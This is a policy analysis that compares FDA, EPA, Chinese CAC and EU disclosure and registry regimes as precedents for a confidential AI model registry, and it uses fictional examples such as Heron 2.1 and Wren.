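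Peter Lurie and colleagues worked at the FDA and could read the letters. For a study published in the *BMJ* in 2015, they split 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 about new drugs into individual reasons for rejection, then looked for each reason in the company's press release. The releases reflected only 93 of 687 reasons, about 14%, as Josh Morrison recounts in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Companies issued no press release for eleven of the letters, and for another thirteen the release matched nothing in the letter.

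A count of this kind gives a small complaint about labelling the same weight as a dangerous side effect, and nobody expects a press release to repeat every technical point. Companies did better at disclosing the demand that mattered most to investors, which was for a new trial of safety or effectiveness. Of the 32 letters that called for one, 19 had a matching statement in the press release. But seven letters reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, and only one of the seven press releases mentioned this, which is hard to explain by the need to be brief.

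The FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) quotes the study as finding that companies left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. This is consistent with the 14% figure, which covers every kind of reason. For safety and efficacy alone, the press releases reflected 52 of 341 reasons, or about 15%.

The FDA's own staff could do this study because they had access to the letters, which outsiders couldn't read. They published totals without revealing what any one letter said. CSPI, where Lurie later became president, recommends more research of this kind on documents that the FDA doesn't disclose. Officials at a confidential AI registry could publish a similar count each year of how often developers' public statements left out test results that were in their filings. Developers' secrets would stay protected, but readers wouldn't learn which developers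 had misled them.

### Publishing the rejection letters

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing complete response letters (CRLs), but the agency didn't act on the proposal. Morrison quotes a later commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, who said that industry's objections had never been the obstacle: "It would take lot of people power to redact CRLs for release."

The FDA changed course in July 2025 and posted more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024. Eglovitch (2025) pointed out in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that all the letters were about products the FDA later approved, and that most were already online in the approval files. The new database mainly made them easier to find.

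The second batch, in September 2025, was the larger change. It contained 89 letters that the FDA had not published before, and the agency promised to release future letters promptly. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells searched press releases, news articles and investor materials for earlier mentions of the applications. They found none in roughly two dozen cases, according to the firm's *FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics*, so the letter appeared to be the first public sign that the application existed. That is a much larger share than the 2016 study would suggest, perhaps because rejected drugs come more often from companies that had announced nothing, but neither source tests this.

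Arnold & Porter's *FDA releases complete response letters for unapproved drugs* (2025) argues that the releases appear to break the FDA's own rules, and that companies had submitted sensitive information under assurances of confidentiality. The argument is strongest for the two dozen unannounced applications, because 21 CFR 314.430 explicitly protects their existence from disclosure. It is less clear for the others, because the rule protects information "contained in the application", and FDA staff write the rejection letters, though they draw on the company's data. The FDA evidently wanted a clearer legal basis for the releases. It drafted a rule to widen the commissioner's power to release letters and to stop presuming that an application's existence is confidential, and in April 2026 then-commissioner Marty Makary asked Congress for explicit authority, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA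 releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused April* (2026).

That same month an unnamed drug company, acting through a law firm, petitioned the FDA for notice before the release of a letter and a chance to respond, according to FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update* (2026). The FDA then stopped publishing letters. It confirmed the pause in July and posted 14 more within days. In early October, after Makary had left, it renewed its commitment to openness. On 12 November, Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported that the releases seemed to have stopped again. The target date for the planned rule's first draft was October 2026, but RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* notes that agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years.

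Publishing the letters seems to have changed what companies say. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* quotes analysts who say that companies now give more detail about rejections and find it harder to depart from the FDA's account. This is the analysts' impression, and nobody appears to have repeated the 2015 count. But the effect is plausible, because a company that expects the FDA to publish the letter has little to gain from a misleading summary.

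Much of the trouble comes from releasing documents that officials expected to stay confidential when they wrote them. Reasons for rejection and manufacturing details appear in the same paragraphs, so someone has to separate them line by line, and the company has grounds to dispute every line. A new registry can avoid most of this work by giving officials separate fields for public findings and confidential details.

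### Registration mistaken for approval

The FDA's listing databases are much closer to a light model registry. Companies that make drugs for the US market must register their factories and list their products. The National Drug Code (NDC) Directory publishes the listings, each with a code for the company, the product and the package. Ozempic is in the directory, and so are many products that the FDA has never reviewed. A "marketing category" field gives the approval number if there is one, and otherwise the basis on which the company sells the product, such as "unapproved drug other".

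The FDA cautions that it has not necessarily verified the information in a directory entry. In 2020 it warned the public about hand sanitisers that contained methanol, which is poisonous. Its list of products to avoid gave NDC numbers for many of them.

Device makers also register their sites and list their products. The FDA must approve the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, and it "clears" many others after comparing them with devices already on sale. Many simple products, such as bandages, need neither. The makers of all these devices can truthfully say they are registered with the FDA, and some advertise it with an official-looking certificate. The FDA doesn't issue these certificates, and in 2021 it wrote to companies producing them for device makers and told them to stop.

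Under federal rules for drugs (21 CFR 207.77) and devices (21 CFR 807.39), registration does not denote approval, and a company that suggests otherwise is guilty of misbranding its product. A model registry law could copy this rule almost word for word. The copied rule would apply to advertisements and sales talks, which a disclaimer beside the registry's logo would not cover. It would not eliminate the problem, since companies still advertise FDA registration decades after the FDA's rule took effect.

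McKernon and colleagues mention the FDA's premarket approval numbers as a precedent for identifying registered models. Each number identifies an approval decision, so a device that needs no approval doesn't have one. The FDA's unique device identifier is a better precedent. Its first part identifies the version or model of a device, and its second part can give the batch, serial number or expiry date. A public database lists the first part, along with the company and product name. For an AI model, the first part would correspond to "Heron 2.1" and the second to the hash of a particular weights file. The company must assign a new identifier when a change to a device produces a new version or model, but the rule largely lets the company decide how big a change that requires.

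### Where the comparison with AI fails

A drug's entry in Drugs@FDA is based on evidence that the company had to produce and officials reviewed. The FDA approved about 56 novel drugs and biological products a year over the past decade and sent a total of 157 rejection letters for such products in the same period, according to American Action Forum's *Novel drug and biologic development*. Some of the rejected products were approved later, so these figures don't give a failure rate, but they show that officials regularly refuse approval. An AI model registry of the kind proposed in 2024 could refuse a submission only for being incomplete.

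The review also makes the drug files worth reading. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA's power over market entry made companies research how their drugs work, in an industry that had been largely opaque. Under the 2024 registry proposal, developers would report only tests they have already run. Publishing the registry's records in full would therefore not give readers anything like an FDA review, because no official would have written one.

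A company pays the FDA more than $4 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to consider. If the drug has a new active ingredient, the agency then aims to finish its review within ten months. An AI developer might replace its model before a review that long was finished.

It is also unclear what a reviewer of a general model would test. Novo Nordisk applied to sell Ozempic for a named disease, so the FDA could ask whether the drug helped patients with that disease and at what risk. Heron is a general assistant with no single intended use. The AI Now Institute doubts that anyone could list a general model's possible harms in advance. It thinks FDA-style review suits particular applications better, but that the underlying model should at least be documented. On that view, the hospital software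 built on Heron could have a file like Ozempic's, while Heron's own record would look more like a drug master file.

Drugs also change less often than AI models. Novo Nordisk needs the FDA's permission before it makes a major change to Ozempic, so the published review still describes roughly what patients inject. Alder Reach can change Heron's safeguards overnight, and a review from the previous week would describe a version that was no longer available.

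## The US chemical inventory and its confidential part

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps a single register of industrial chemicals in two parts, one that anyone can search and one closed to the public. The second part is closed because a chemical's name can itself be a secret, since an exact name describes the structure of a molecule and competitors could learn from it what to copy. By contrast, the FDA publishes a drug's name once the drug is on sale and withholds the manufacturing method.

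The register, called the Inventory, dates from the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976. It covers chemicals in products such as paints, plastics and fuels, while other laws deal with drugs, food and pesticides. In August 2025 the full file contained 86,862 chemicals, 42,578 of them in commercial use, according to EPA's *Now Available* (2025).

A listing doesn't mean that EPA found a chemical safe. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979. A company that wants to make a chemical not on the Inventory must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts. The notice describes the substance and its planned uses, and includes any test data the company has. But the law did not generally require companies to test a new chemical before sending the notice, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability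 Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### An entry without a name

If a substance's identity is not confidential, the public part gives its exact name and a standard registry number that chemists use. If the identity is confidential, EPA publishes a generic name and an accession number instead, under the rule in eCFR's *Determining whether a chemical substance is on the Inventory*. The exact name appears only in the confidential part. EPA's *How to Access the TSCA Inventory* lists the other fields that stay public. An entry for a fictional substance might look like this:

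| Public field | Example | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Generic name | Substituted alkyl phenol | The broad chemical family |
| Accession number | 299999 | Which confidential listing this is |
| Premanufacture notice | P-17-0999 | Which filing introduced the substance |
| Commercial status | Active | Companies currently make, import or process it |
| Regulatory flag | S | Companies must notify EPA before certain new uses |
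| Unique identifier | A code assigned by EPA | Which other documents concern the same substance |
| Expiry date | 14 March 2029 | When secrecy ends unless a company renews it |

The company proposes the generic name and has an obvious reason to make it vague. EPA's *Guidance for Creating Generic Names for Confidential Chemical Substance Identity Reporting* therefore asks for a name that describes the substance's structure and masks only the confidential parts. A model registry would need similar guidance for its less detailed public answers, because a developer might otherwise describe the fictional Heron 2.1 as "software".

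The regulatory flag is also worth copying. It shows that EPA has restricted a substance but doesn't reveal which one. Heron's public entry could likewise show that officials have attached a condition to the model, even if publishing the condition would reveal a security flaw.

### Asking about a confidential listing

Hiding names creates a problem for other manufacturers, who need to know whether a substance is new. Suppose a fictional company, Tarn Coatings, develops a paint additive. Its chemists search the public part for the exact name and find nothing, but several entries have generic names that might fit. Tarn must file a premanufacture notice and wait, unless the additive is on the confidential list and therefore counts as an existing chemical.

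Tarn can ask EPA, which will answer only a company with a genuine ("bona fide") intent to make or import the substance. Tarn has to submit:

- the exact chemical identity
- a signed statement that it intends to make the substance commercially
- a short account of its research so far and the main intended use
- an infrared spectrum, a measurement that works rather like a fingerprint of the substance
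- the likely factory and manufacturing process
- the date on which it would file a premanufacture notice if the substance proved to be new.

EPA then searches the confidential list and replies within 30 days of receiving a complete submission. If the additive is on the list, EPA tells Tarn so but doesn't show it the confidential record. EPA also tells whoever originally reported the substance that another company has shown a genuine intent to make it and has been told it is on the list.

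These requirements make it hard for a competitor to use queries to discover confidential substances. It must already know the exact substance, so it can't send EPA a vague description and ask for similar ones. Under the rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Chemical identity*, a company that wants its substance's identity kept confidential must agree that EPA may answer such queries, so it can hardly object to the answer.

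### The same query from a model buyer

The hospital that could not find Wren on the public list of models could use a similar query to learn why, without seeing Wren's training compute.

The hospital would send the registry the developer's name, the model's name and version, and a signed statement that it planned to use the model. If officials found a record, they would reply "registered". If they found none, they would need Wren's compute figure, which the hospital doesn't have. EPA's rules deal with this kind of missing information much as the FDA's drug master files do. A foreign supplier that withholds a substance's exact identity from an importer must send that identity directly to EPA and refer to the importer's query.

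Wren's developer could do the same with its compute. If it reported 9 × 10^25 operations, officials would tell the hospital that Wren did not need to be registered. If it reported 1.1 × 10^26, they would tell the hospital not to use Wren until the developer had registered it. If the developer sent nothing within 30 days, the query would lapse, and the hospital would have a good reason to buy from someone else.

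The answer would still depend on the developer's honesty, since officials would have only the developer's own figure. A hospital that uses Wren over the internet also has no file to examine, whereas Tarn can measure a sample of its additive. The registry could confirm that a model called Wren was registered, but not that the hospital's requests were going to that model.

Thirty days is also a long time to wait for permission to use software. For ordinary purchases, buyers would need a searchable list of registered models, and they would submit a query only if a model was missing from it.

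Another EPA query is open to companies that process a chemical as well as those that make it, so it is closer to a buyer's position. Some rules require notice before a significant new use of a substance, but give only the substance's generic name or keep the use confidential. J. J. Keller's *Applicability determination when the specific chemical identity is confidential* reproduces the procedure for asking whether such a rule covers a company's plans. A hospital could similarly ask whether any confidential condition on Heron ruled out medical use.

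### Claims that almost nobody checked

Before 2016, companies could easily keep information in the confidential part and had little reason to take it out. EPA officials told GAO that about 95% of premanufacture notices contained some information claimed as confidential. A claim might cover only a production figure or a factory's location, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how many new chemicals had secret names. *Thousands of Chemical Names and Ingredients Kept Under Wraps At EPA*, by the campaign group EWG, counted confidentiality claims on the identities of 13,596 of the 20,403 chemicals added since 1976, or two-thirds.

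EPA could challenge a confidentiality claim, but it had the staff to challenge only about 14 a year. Companies withdrew nearly all of the claims it challenged, which suggests that they made some claims they weren't prepared to defend. It doesn't show that nearly all claims were false, because officials chose to challenge those that looked both doubtful and important. A 1992 EPA study had already found extensive problems with inappropriate claims.

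EPA also generally could not share confidential filings with state regulators. In a study done with the cooperation of EPA and chemical companies, Illinois regulators found the toxicity data useful for planning emergency responses to accidents. They also identified companies that had apparently failed to send the state legally required information that they had sent to EPA. If only one agency could read a model registry, that agency would miss discrepancies of this kind.

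Wider sharing needs safeguards. Federal agencies that received the filings had to lock them away when not in use and keep them off systems open to the internet. These precautions were sensible, given that another federal chemical database was later breached.

### The 2016 reform

In June 2016, Congress amended TSCA through the Lautenberg Act. A company must now substantiate most confidentiality claims, which means explaining why the information deserves protection. It must do this when it makes the claim, as the Environmental Defense Fund points out in comments on EPA's reviews (EDF 2020).

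EPA then has 90 days to review every claim to keep a specific chemical identity confidential once the substance is on the market, and at least 25% of most other confidentiality claims. If it approves a claim for an identity, it assigns the substance a unique identifier. The reform also expanded access to confidential filings, according to an EPA statement on OMB.report, a website that collects federal paperwork.

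Some information is exempt from substantiation, routine review and expiry, such as the identity of a substance that the company has not yet offered for sale. An AI registry could treat an unreleased model the same way and start requiring reasons for confidentiality on launch day.

EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* gives the results of confidential business information (CBI) reviews for cases received from June 2016 to April 2025.

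| Outcome | Cases | Share of final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewed claims approved | 6,483 | 61% |
| All reviewed claims denied | 3,042 | 28% |
| Some approved, some denied | 1,168 | 11% |
| Total final decisions | 10,693 | 100% |

Companies withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases. EPA rejected at least some of the claims in 4,210 cases, about two of every five it decided. That is about 480 cases a year, compared with about 14 challenges a year before the reform. A denial doesn't prove bad faith, because a valid claim can fail if the company explains it badly. But with so many rejections, a registry would be unwise to accept every claim without reading it.

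### How large the confidential part is

In March 2010, EPA put the Inventory online free of charge. At the time, it listed more than 84,000 chemicals, and EPA could not publicly identify nearly 17,000 of them, about 20% (EPA 2010).

Many of those chemicals were no longer in use. Under the 2016 reform, EPA asked companies which ones they still made, imported or processed, and found 40,655 active chemicals. EPA (2019) reported that 32,898 of these had public identities, which leaves 7,757 confidential ones, or 19%. The number of confidential chemicals therefore fell from 17,000 mostly because EPA was now counting only active ones, and their share of the total barely changed.

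Reviews and corrections have since made more names public. EPA's *Updates to Confidential Status of Chemicals on the TSCA Inventory* lists 377 names released in 2021, 579 in 2023 and 1,109 in 2024, a total of 2,065. Subtracting these from the 2019 figure leaves about 5,700 active chemicals with confidential names. This estimate is rough because it leaves out later releases and new confidential substances.

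The 377 names released in 2021 lost their protection after a manufacturer reported them as non-confidential. EPA had expected to release 390, but its *Now Available* (2021) explains that the other 13 accession numbers belonged to substances already on the public list or came from reporting errors. A registry's operator can find some entries that don't need to be confidential just by comparing its own records.

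### The backlog

The reform also required EPA to review the confidential identities of active chemicals already on the Inventory, which covered more than 4,805 substances in 5,787 submissions. The first deadline was February 2024. EPA extended it twice, by a year each time, to 19 February 2026. The law allows no more than two years of extensions.

EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) Review of CBI Claims* (2025) attributes delays to the number and complexity of submissions, a shortage of money and staff, a court ruling that required more rule-making, and computer problems. Some very large files contributed to a halt in reviews that lasted about nine months. Because of technical faults, EPA sent out final decisions on only 254 of 520 chemicals in 2024.

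New claims have also accumulated. The statistics page lists 17,364 cases under review in April 2025, but this is probably a mistake, because the page's other totals imply 7,520 and EPA had reported 7,121 the previous October. Even 7,520 cases is a lot of work for an agency that is supposed to decide within 90 days.

Officials would have far less to review in a registry of frontier models. EPA received nearly 3,000 cases a year, whereas ten developers each registering a model every month would produce 120 records a year. Officials could read every claim if developers were asked for a short reason for each field on the filing form and weren't encouraged to upload enormous files.

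### Secrets with an expiry date

Most claims made since the reform expire after ten years, so the first ones reached that limit on 22 June 2026. Under EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026), the agency must warn companies at least 60 days before a claim expires. A company that wants up to ten more years must ask at least 30 days before the expiry date and explain why it still needs secrecy. If the company doesn't ask, EPA may publish the information without further notice.

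In 2005, chemical company representatives told GAO that having to reassert confidentiality claims would not disrupt the industry if the requirement took effect after a considerable period, such as five years or more.

The ten years of protection for a chemical's identity run from the first approved claim for that substance. Later filings don't restart this period, so a company can't use them to keep the identity secret indefinitely. An AI model registry would need a similar rule, because developers update their models often and each new version could otherwise renew the protection of an old design.

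EPA must decide every extension request, not just a sample. If it is late, the information stays confidential until it decides, according to its slides for companies, *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). For claims other than chemical identity, companies may also ask EPA to rely on the reasons they gave in the original filing, but those reasons are a poor guide to whether the secret still has any value ten years later.

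UL, a safety and compliance company, noted that the first public list of expiring confidentiality claims had 294 entries and did not include chemical identities. Once a claim expires, EPA may publish the information but is not required to, so someone may still have to ask for it.

Ten years is much too long to keep most facts about an AI model confidential. Information whose confidentiality expired in 2026 would date from 2016, before researchers introduced the transformer. A model registry could keep size and compute confidential for one or two years, and an architecture for longer if competitors had still not worked it out.

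### Health studies and the case for secret names

TSCA gives health and safety studies less confidentiality protection than other filings. According to J. J. Keller's *EPA disclosure of data*, the law protects information from these studies only where disclosure would reveal how a company makes or processes a chemical, or the proportions of chemicals in a mixture.

Companies and EPA have argued over whether that protection covers the chemical's name. If EPA publishes a study showing that "substituted alkyl phenol" damages the liver, few readers can tell whether they have been exposed to it. In 2010, EPA said it expected to deny requests to keep a name in a health study secret unless the name explicitly revealed process information or a mixture's proportions. An article in Chemical Regulation Reporter (2018) argued that this position went against TSCA's text and history and nearly 30 years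 of EPA policy. According to the article, Congress wanted the public to have enough information to evaluate a study but also wanted EPA to protect secret chemical identities.

The commercial argument for confidentiality is that a company may spend years finding a useful molecule, and a competitor that learns its structure can skip most of that work. Hathaway, Rawson and colleagues warn in *TSCA §14—Protection of Confidential Information* that competitors could reverse engineer products or processes from information that companies give to EPA. This is a good reason to protect a new substance, but a weaker one if competitors can already buy and analyse the substance, and weaker still if a study shows serious harm.

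AI developers could not make the same argument about a model's name, since "Heron 2.1" reveals nothing about how the model works. A registry could therefore publish safety results under the real name, which would make them much more useful to buyers. But TSCA's exceptions protect only processes and proportions, so a registry law would need a separate exception for hazardous information, such as a prompt that defeats Heron's safeguards.

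### The European register

The EU's chemical register, REACH, requires companies to register each substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. According to McKernon and colleagues, companies must file the substance's identity and uses along with toxicological and other safety data, and the European Chemicals Agency and member states evaluate the filings. The draft that GAO examined in 2005 also required a chemical safety report from ten tonnes a year. In the United States at that time, EPA had to justify a separate rule before it could compel testing, which could take two to ten years, and it had done so for only 185 of about 82,000 chemicals. Industry representatives told GAO that they would not object to giving EPA the information they sent to the EU or other governments, and that doing so would add little cost. A US model registry could likewise accept a copy of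 the documentation form that a developer had already completed for the EU.

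## China's algorithm and generative AI filings

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), the internet regulator, runs two filing systems for AI. In both, officials receive a long file, but the public sees only a few lines. The older system, the algorithm registry, records services that companies have already launched. The newer one covers generative AI. Its Chinese name also means "filing", but officials test these services before the public can use them.

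### The algorithm registry

The registry dates from rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide what posts, videos or products a user sees. The CAC announced the rules in 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, lists five types of algorithm under the rules: those that generate content, personalise it, rank it, search or filter it, or make dispatch decisions. In January 2023 the duty to file was extended to "deep synthesis", meaning artificial text, voices, music, images and virtual people. Sheehan (2024) says in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that face-swapping apps helped shape China's rules.

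A company must file only if its service has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people. A video app's feed clearly qualifies, but software that schedules work inside a factory presumably doesn't, even if it uses a lot of computing power.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise's article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes the filing rule, which requires a company to enter online, within ten working days of launch, its name, the form of its service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. Because companies write the public text separately, officials don't have to redact the confidential file line by line, the way FDA staff redact rejection letters. But companies have an incentive to disclose as little in that text as officials will accept.

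The CAC published the first thirty entries in August 2022. Sheehan and Du (2022) found in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that an entry was usually a single page with six short answers, under headings such as "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". The social network Weibo explained its list of trending searches with a formula that adds together a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this.

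Sheehan and Du learned more from the user manual, which anyone could download from the registry's website. Its screenshots show parts of the form that companies fill in but the registry doesn't publish. Companies must name every dataset they used for training, give its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They also upload their "Algorithm Security Self-Assessment" as a PDF. The manual mentions further sections on strategy and risk prevention but doesn't show them. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies also gave officials their code, although some observers had assumed they did.

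Outsiders therefore learned more about the registry from the blank form than from thirty completed entries. Any registry could publish its form without exposing developers' secrets, and readers would at least know which questions officials had asked.

Officials may not understand all the answers. Sheehan and Du cite a report that staff from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms at a meeting with the CAC.

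### Filing a generative AI service

China issued its generative AI rules in July 2023. They require a security assessment and refer companies back to the algorithm registry, so on paper a company could launch a chatbot and file within ten working days. In practice, the CAC added a second procedure that comes before launch. Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it described it to Bit Wise between April and June 2024. It goes roughly like this:

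1. The company completes the ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality.
2. If the public will use the service, the company prepares a second, much larger file for the CAC's provincial office.
3. It gives officials test accounts, so that they can question the model themselves.
4. If the answers don't satisfy them, the company adjusts the model and officials test it again.
5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the service goes on a public list.

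The lawyers' accounts conflict on whether companies start the second filing or wait for officials to request it, and on whether provincial offices run the tests or just forward documents to Beijing. Some lawyers had heard that the CAC pays outside agencies to do the testing.

The larger file has at least five attachments:

- a security self-assessment report
- the service agreement
- the rules that staff follow when they label training data
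- a list of keywords that the service blocks
- a set of test questions.

The self-assessment report is the main document, and the CAC publishes none of it. The ordinary safety argument for withholding the keyword list is that anyone who had it could word requests to avoid the filter. The list would also show citizens which subjects a chatbot must not discuss, so withholding it both protects the filter and hides the censorship. Outsiders can't tell how much of the list serves each purpose.

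Many apps have no model of their own and send users' requests to one that another company has filed. These apps only register with a local CAC office. The arrangement resembles the FDA's drug master files, because the model's developer files once and its customers rely on that filing.

### What Apple's entry shows

In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven generative AI services that run on phones had completed their filings. Each entry named the brand of phone that the service was for, as 李 (2026), in *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列*, reported for a Guangzhou newspaper. One was Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's devices. Its filing number appears in 凤凰网科技's *苹果iPhone 15 Pro及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026), a report by the technology desk of the news site Phoenix. The public facts are:

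| Public fact | Apple's entry | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Apple智能 (Apple Intelligence) | The brand, but not the model behind it |
| Company | Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) Co. | Who is legally responsible |
| Filing number | Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 | Where Apple filed, and the code to look up |
| Filing date | 8 July 2026 | When the filing was complete |
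| Scope | Apple phones | Which devices the filing covers |

The entry doesn't show whose model produces the answers, so readers had to learn that from the press. Reuters reported in August that Apple had trained a language model for China with Alibaba's help, and Alibaba said its Qwen model would be built into Apple Intelligence. 凤凰网科技's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026) includes both statements and reports that Apple extended the filing to tablets and laptops in November.

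The entry revealed Apple's plans. Almost four months before Apple opened a test version on 4 November, many observers took the entry as a sign that the features would soon reach Chinese phones. Apple planned the full release for December. A registry that lists a product before launch usually gives competitors this kind of warning.

### Checking a displayed number

The latest notice of completed filings from the CAC (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), requires an app that uses generative AI to name the model and show a filing number in a prominent place or on its product page. An app with only a local registration can show its registration number instead.

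Until recently, users had to check algorithm filing numbers on one website and generative AI filing numbers in provincial announcements that the CAC compiled from time to time. On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single system for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services, and closed the old algorithm site (国家网信办's official notice, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告*, 2026). Anyone can search the new system by company, filing name or filing number, according to IT之家's *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线* (2026).

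A user can enter an app's filing number on the search page and check that the company and service listed match those shown in the app. An app store could do the same before it accepts an app. Official records can also refer to each other by number. On 29 September, Apple renewed the Chinese filings for several iPhones and added the numbers of three AI services to them. It added the numbers for the iPhone 15 Pro and later models but not for the basic iPhone 15, which matches the list of phones that can run Apple Intelligence.

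If an unrelated company copied Apple's number, the search would show the wrong company name. The check is weaker for apps that use someone else's model. A homework app may properly display Alibaba's number, but its developer could still display it after quietly switching to an unfiled model. The app's own local registration identifies who is responsible for the app, but showing which model answers would require technical proof, such as a digital certificate.

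The Chinese system avoids one problem with the 2024 proposal for a US registry. The hospital that couldn't find Wren on the list couldn't tell whether the model was too small to need registration, because its training compute was secret. In China, the duty to file depends mainly on whether a company offers the service to the public, which users can see, so they have good reason to be suspicious if a popular chatbot displays no filing number. The boundary is less clear for products sold to businesses, some of which apparently also have to file.

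### How heavy the filing is

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the full filing and local offices had registered another 955 apps. At the end of 2025, the figures were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In ten months, the CAC added 497 filings and local offices added 520 apps. These figures count services, so they don't show how many different models China has.

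Filing seems to have become faster. Officials in Beijing, where companies had filed 216 models by February 2026, said that individual guidance had cut the average time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That average presumably covers only companies that finished. Apple may have waited much longer. Its filing number contains what looks like a date, 16 June 2025, and if Apple applied that day, its filing took almost thirteen months.

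The CAC doesn't publish refusals. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always change the model and try again, though some may have to keep trying for a long time. The best outside estimate of how many models complete the filing is from May 2024, when the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models and found that about 45% had done so. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. If none of those 60 had filed, the share among the rest was about 56%. The other 44% would include models from companies that were still waiting, had given up or had never applied, and the public list doesn't show which.

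The penalties are also hard for outsiders to assess. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 products by July. That is over six times the number of services and apps on the lists, but the campaign covered many kinds of violation, and the total doesn't show how many products lacked a filing.

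### Whether it is a licence

Scholars have disagreed about whether registration amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who cites lawyers' observations that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and didn't need a licence. Sheehan concluded that regulators treated registration "more like a licensing regime", withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model.

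For chatbots and other services that the public uses directly, Sheehan's description fits the evidence better. Officials test the model before launch and can keep it off the market by not accepting the filing. The state press also calls this approval, as in China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). Zhang's description suits the ordinary algorithm registry and probably the local registration of apps. However, the detailed evidence about testing is from 2024, and in August of that year the head of the CAC promised to simplify the process and reduce its cost to companies.

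The approval concerns a narrow set of risks. Everyone interviewed for Bit Wise expected the tests to focus on what the model says about forbidden subjects. Customers could still misread the filing number as a general guarantee of safety.

Officials can still use test accounts to check a developer's claims about how a model answers questions. They don't need the weights, the code or much technical knowledge, and an account costs the company almost nothing. But officials can't use an account to check where the training data came from, and a good result applies only to the version they tested.

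The rules require companies to update their filings, but few seem to report later changes. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists only one changed filing out of more than a thousand. Developers surely altered far more models than that in those two months, so either most alterations don't have to be reported or companies aren't reporting them. The Qwen number in the iPhone records ends in 20230901. If that is a date, one filing has covered the service for three years, during which Alibaba released several generations of the model.

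### What the entries leave out

Observers can use the lists to see which companies are active, when they are about to launch and where they are based. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) puts the capital's share of filed models at 30%. Provincial offices also publish their own lists, so new entries can appear before the national notice. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported six new filings in Shanghai and three in Guangdong on 11 November, according to links in its *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

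Readers of the public filings can't learn a model's size, its training data, its test results or what changes officials required. The self-assessment report would provide some of this information, but outsiders never see it, including academics and former employees who might spot a false statement. They therefore can't compare it with the service on offer.

The registry's purpose explains many of its fields. Convergence Analysis describes it as mainly a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social agenda. The generative AI rules require chatbots to express "core socialist values", and the blocked keywords help enforce this. Sheehan and Du compare the registry with model cards, the short descriptions that some developers publish with their models. Model cards often report whether a model works equally well for different groups of people, so readers can judge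 its bias. Under the Chinese system, the government makes such judgements and decides what counts as a security risk.

A registry meant to prevent theft or misuse of frontier models would need information that China's filings are not known to require, such as training compute and the measures that protect a model's weights. Alder Reach would have to file the fictional Heron 2.1 in China because the public can talk to it. If Alder Reach kept the model for its own research, it probably wouldn't have to file.

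## The European Union's database and its confidential model files

The European Union's AI Act has separate disclosure rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Companies that sell AI systems for sensitive uses, such as choosing between job applicants, must describe them in a public database. Companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the fictional Heron 2.1, keep confidential technical files that officials can ask to see.

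The final Act, passed in 2024, does not require developers to register large models in the database. In June 2023 the European Parliament had wanted them to do so and to disclose their data sources, computing power and test results there. Hadfield and colleagues criticised a similar draft.

### What a public entry contains

The database covers the uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, decisions about welfare benefits and identifying people by their faces. Article 49 of the amended Act requires the provider to register itself and its system before launch, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The provider is the company or public body that puts the system on the market, or into use, under its own name.

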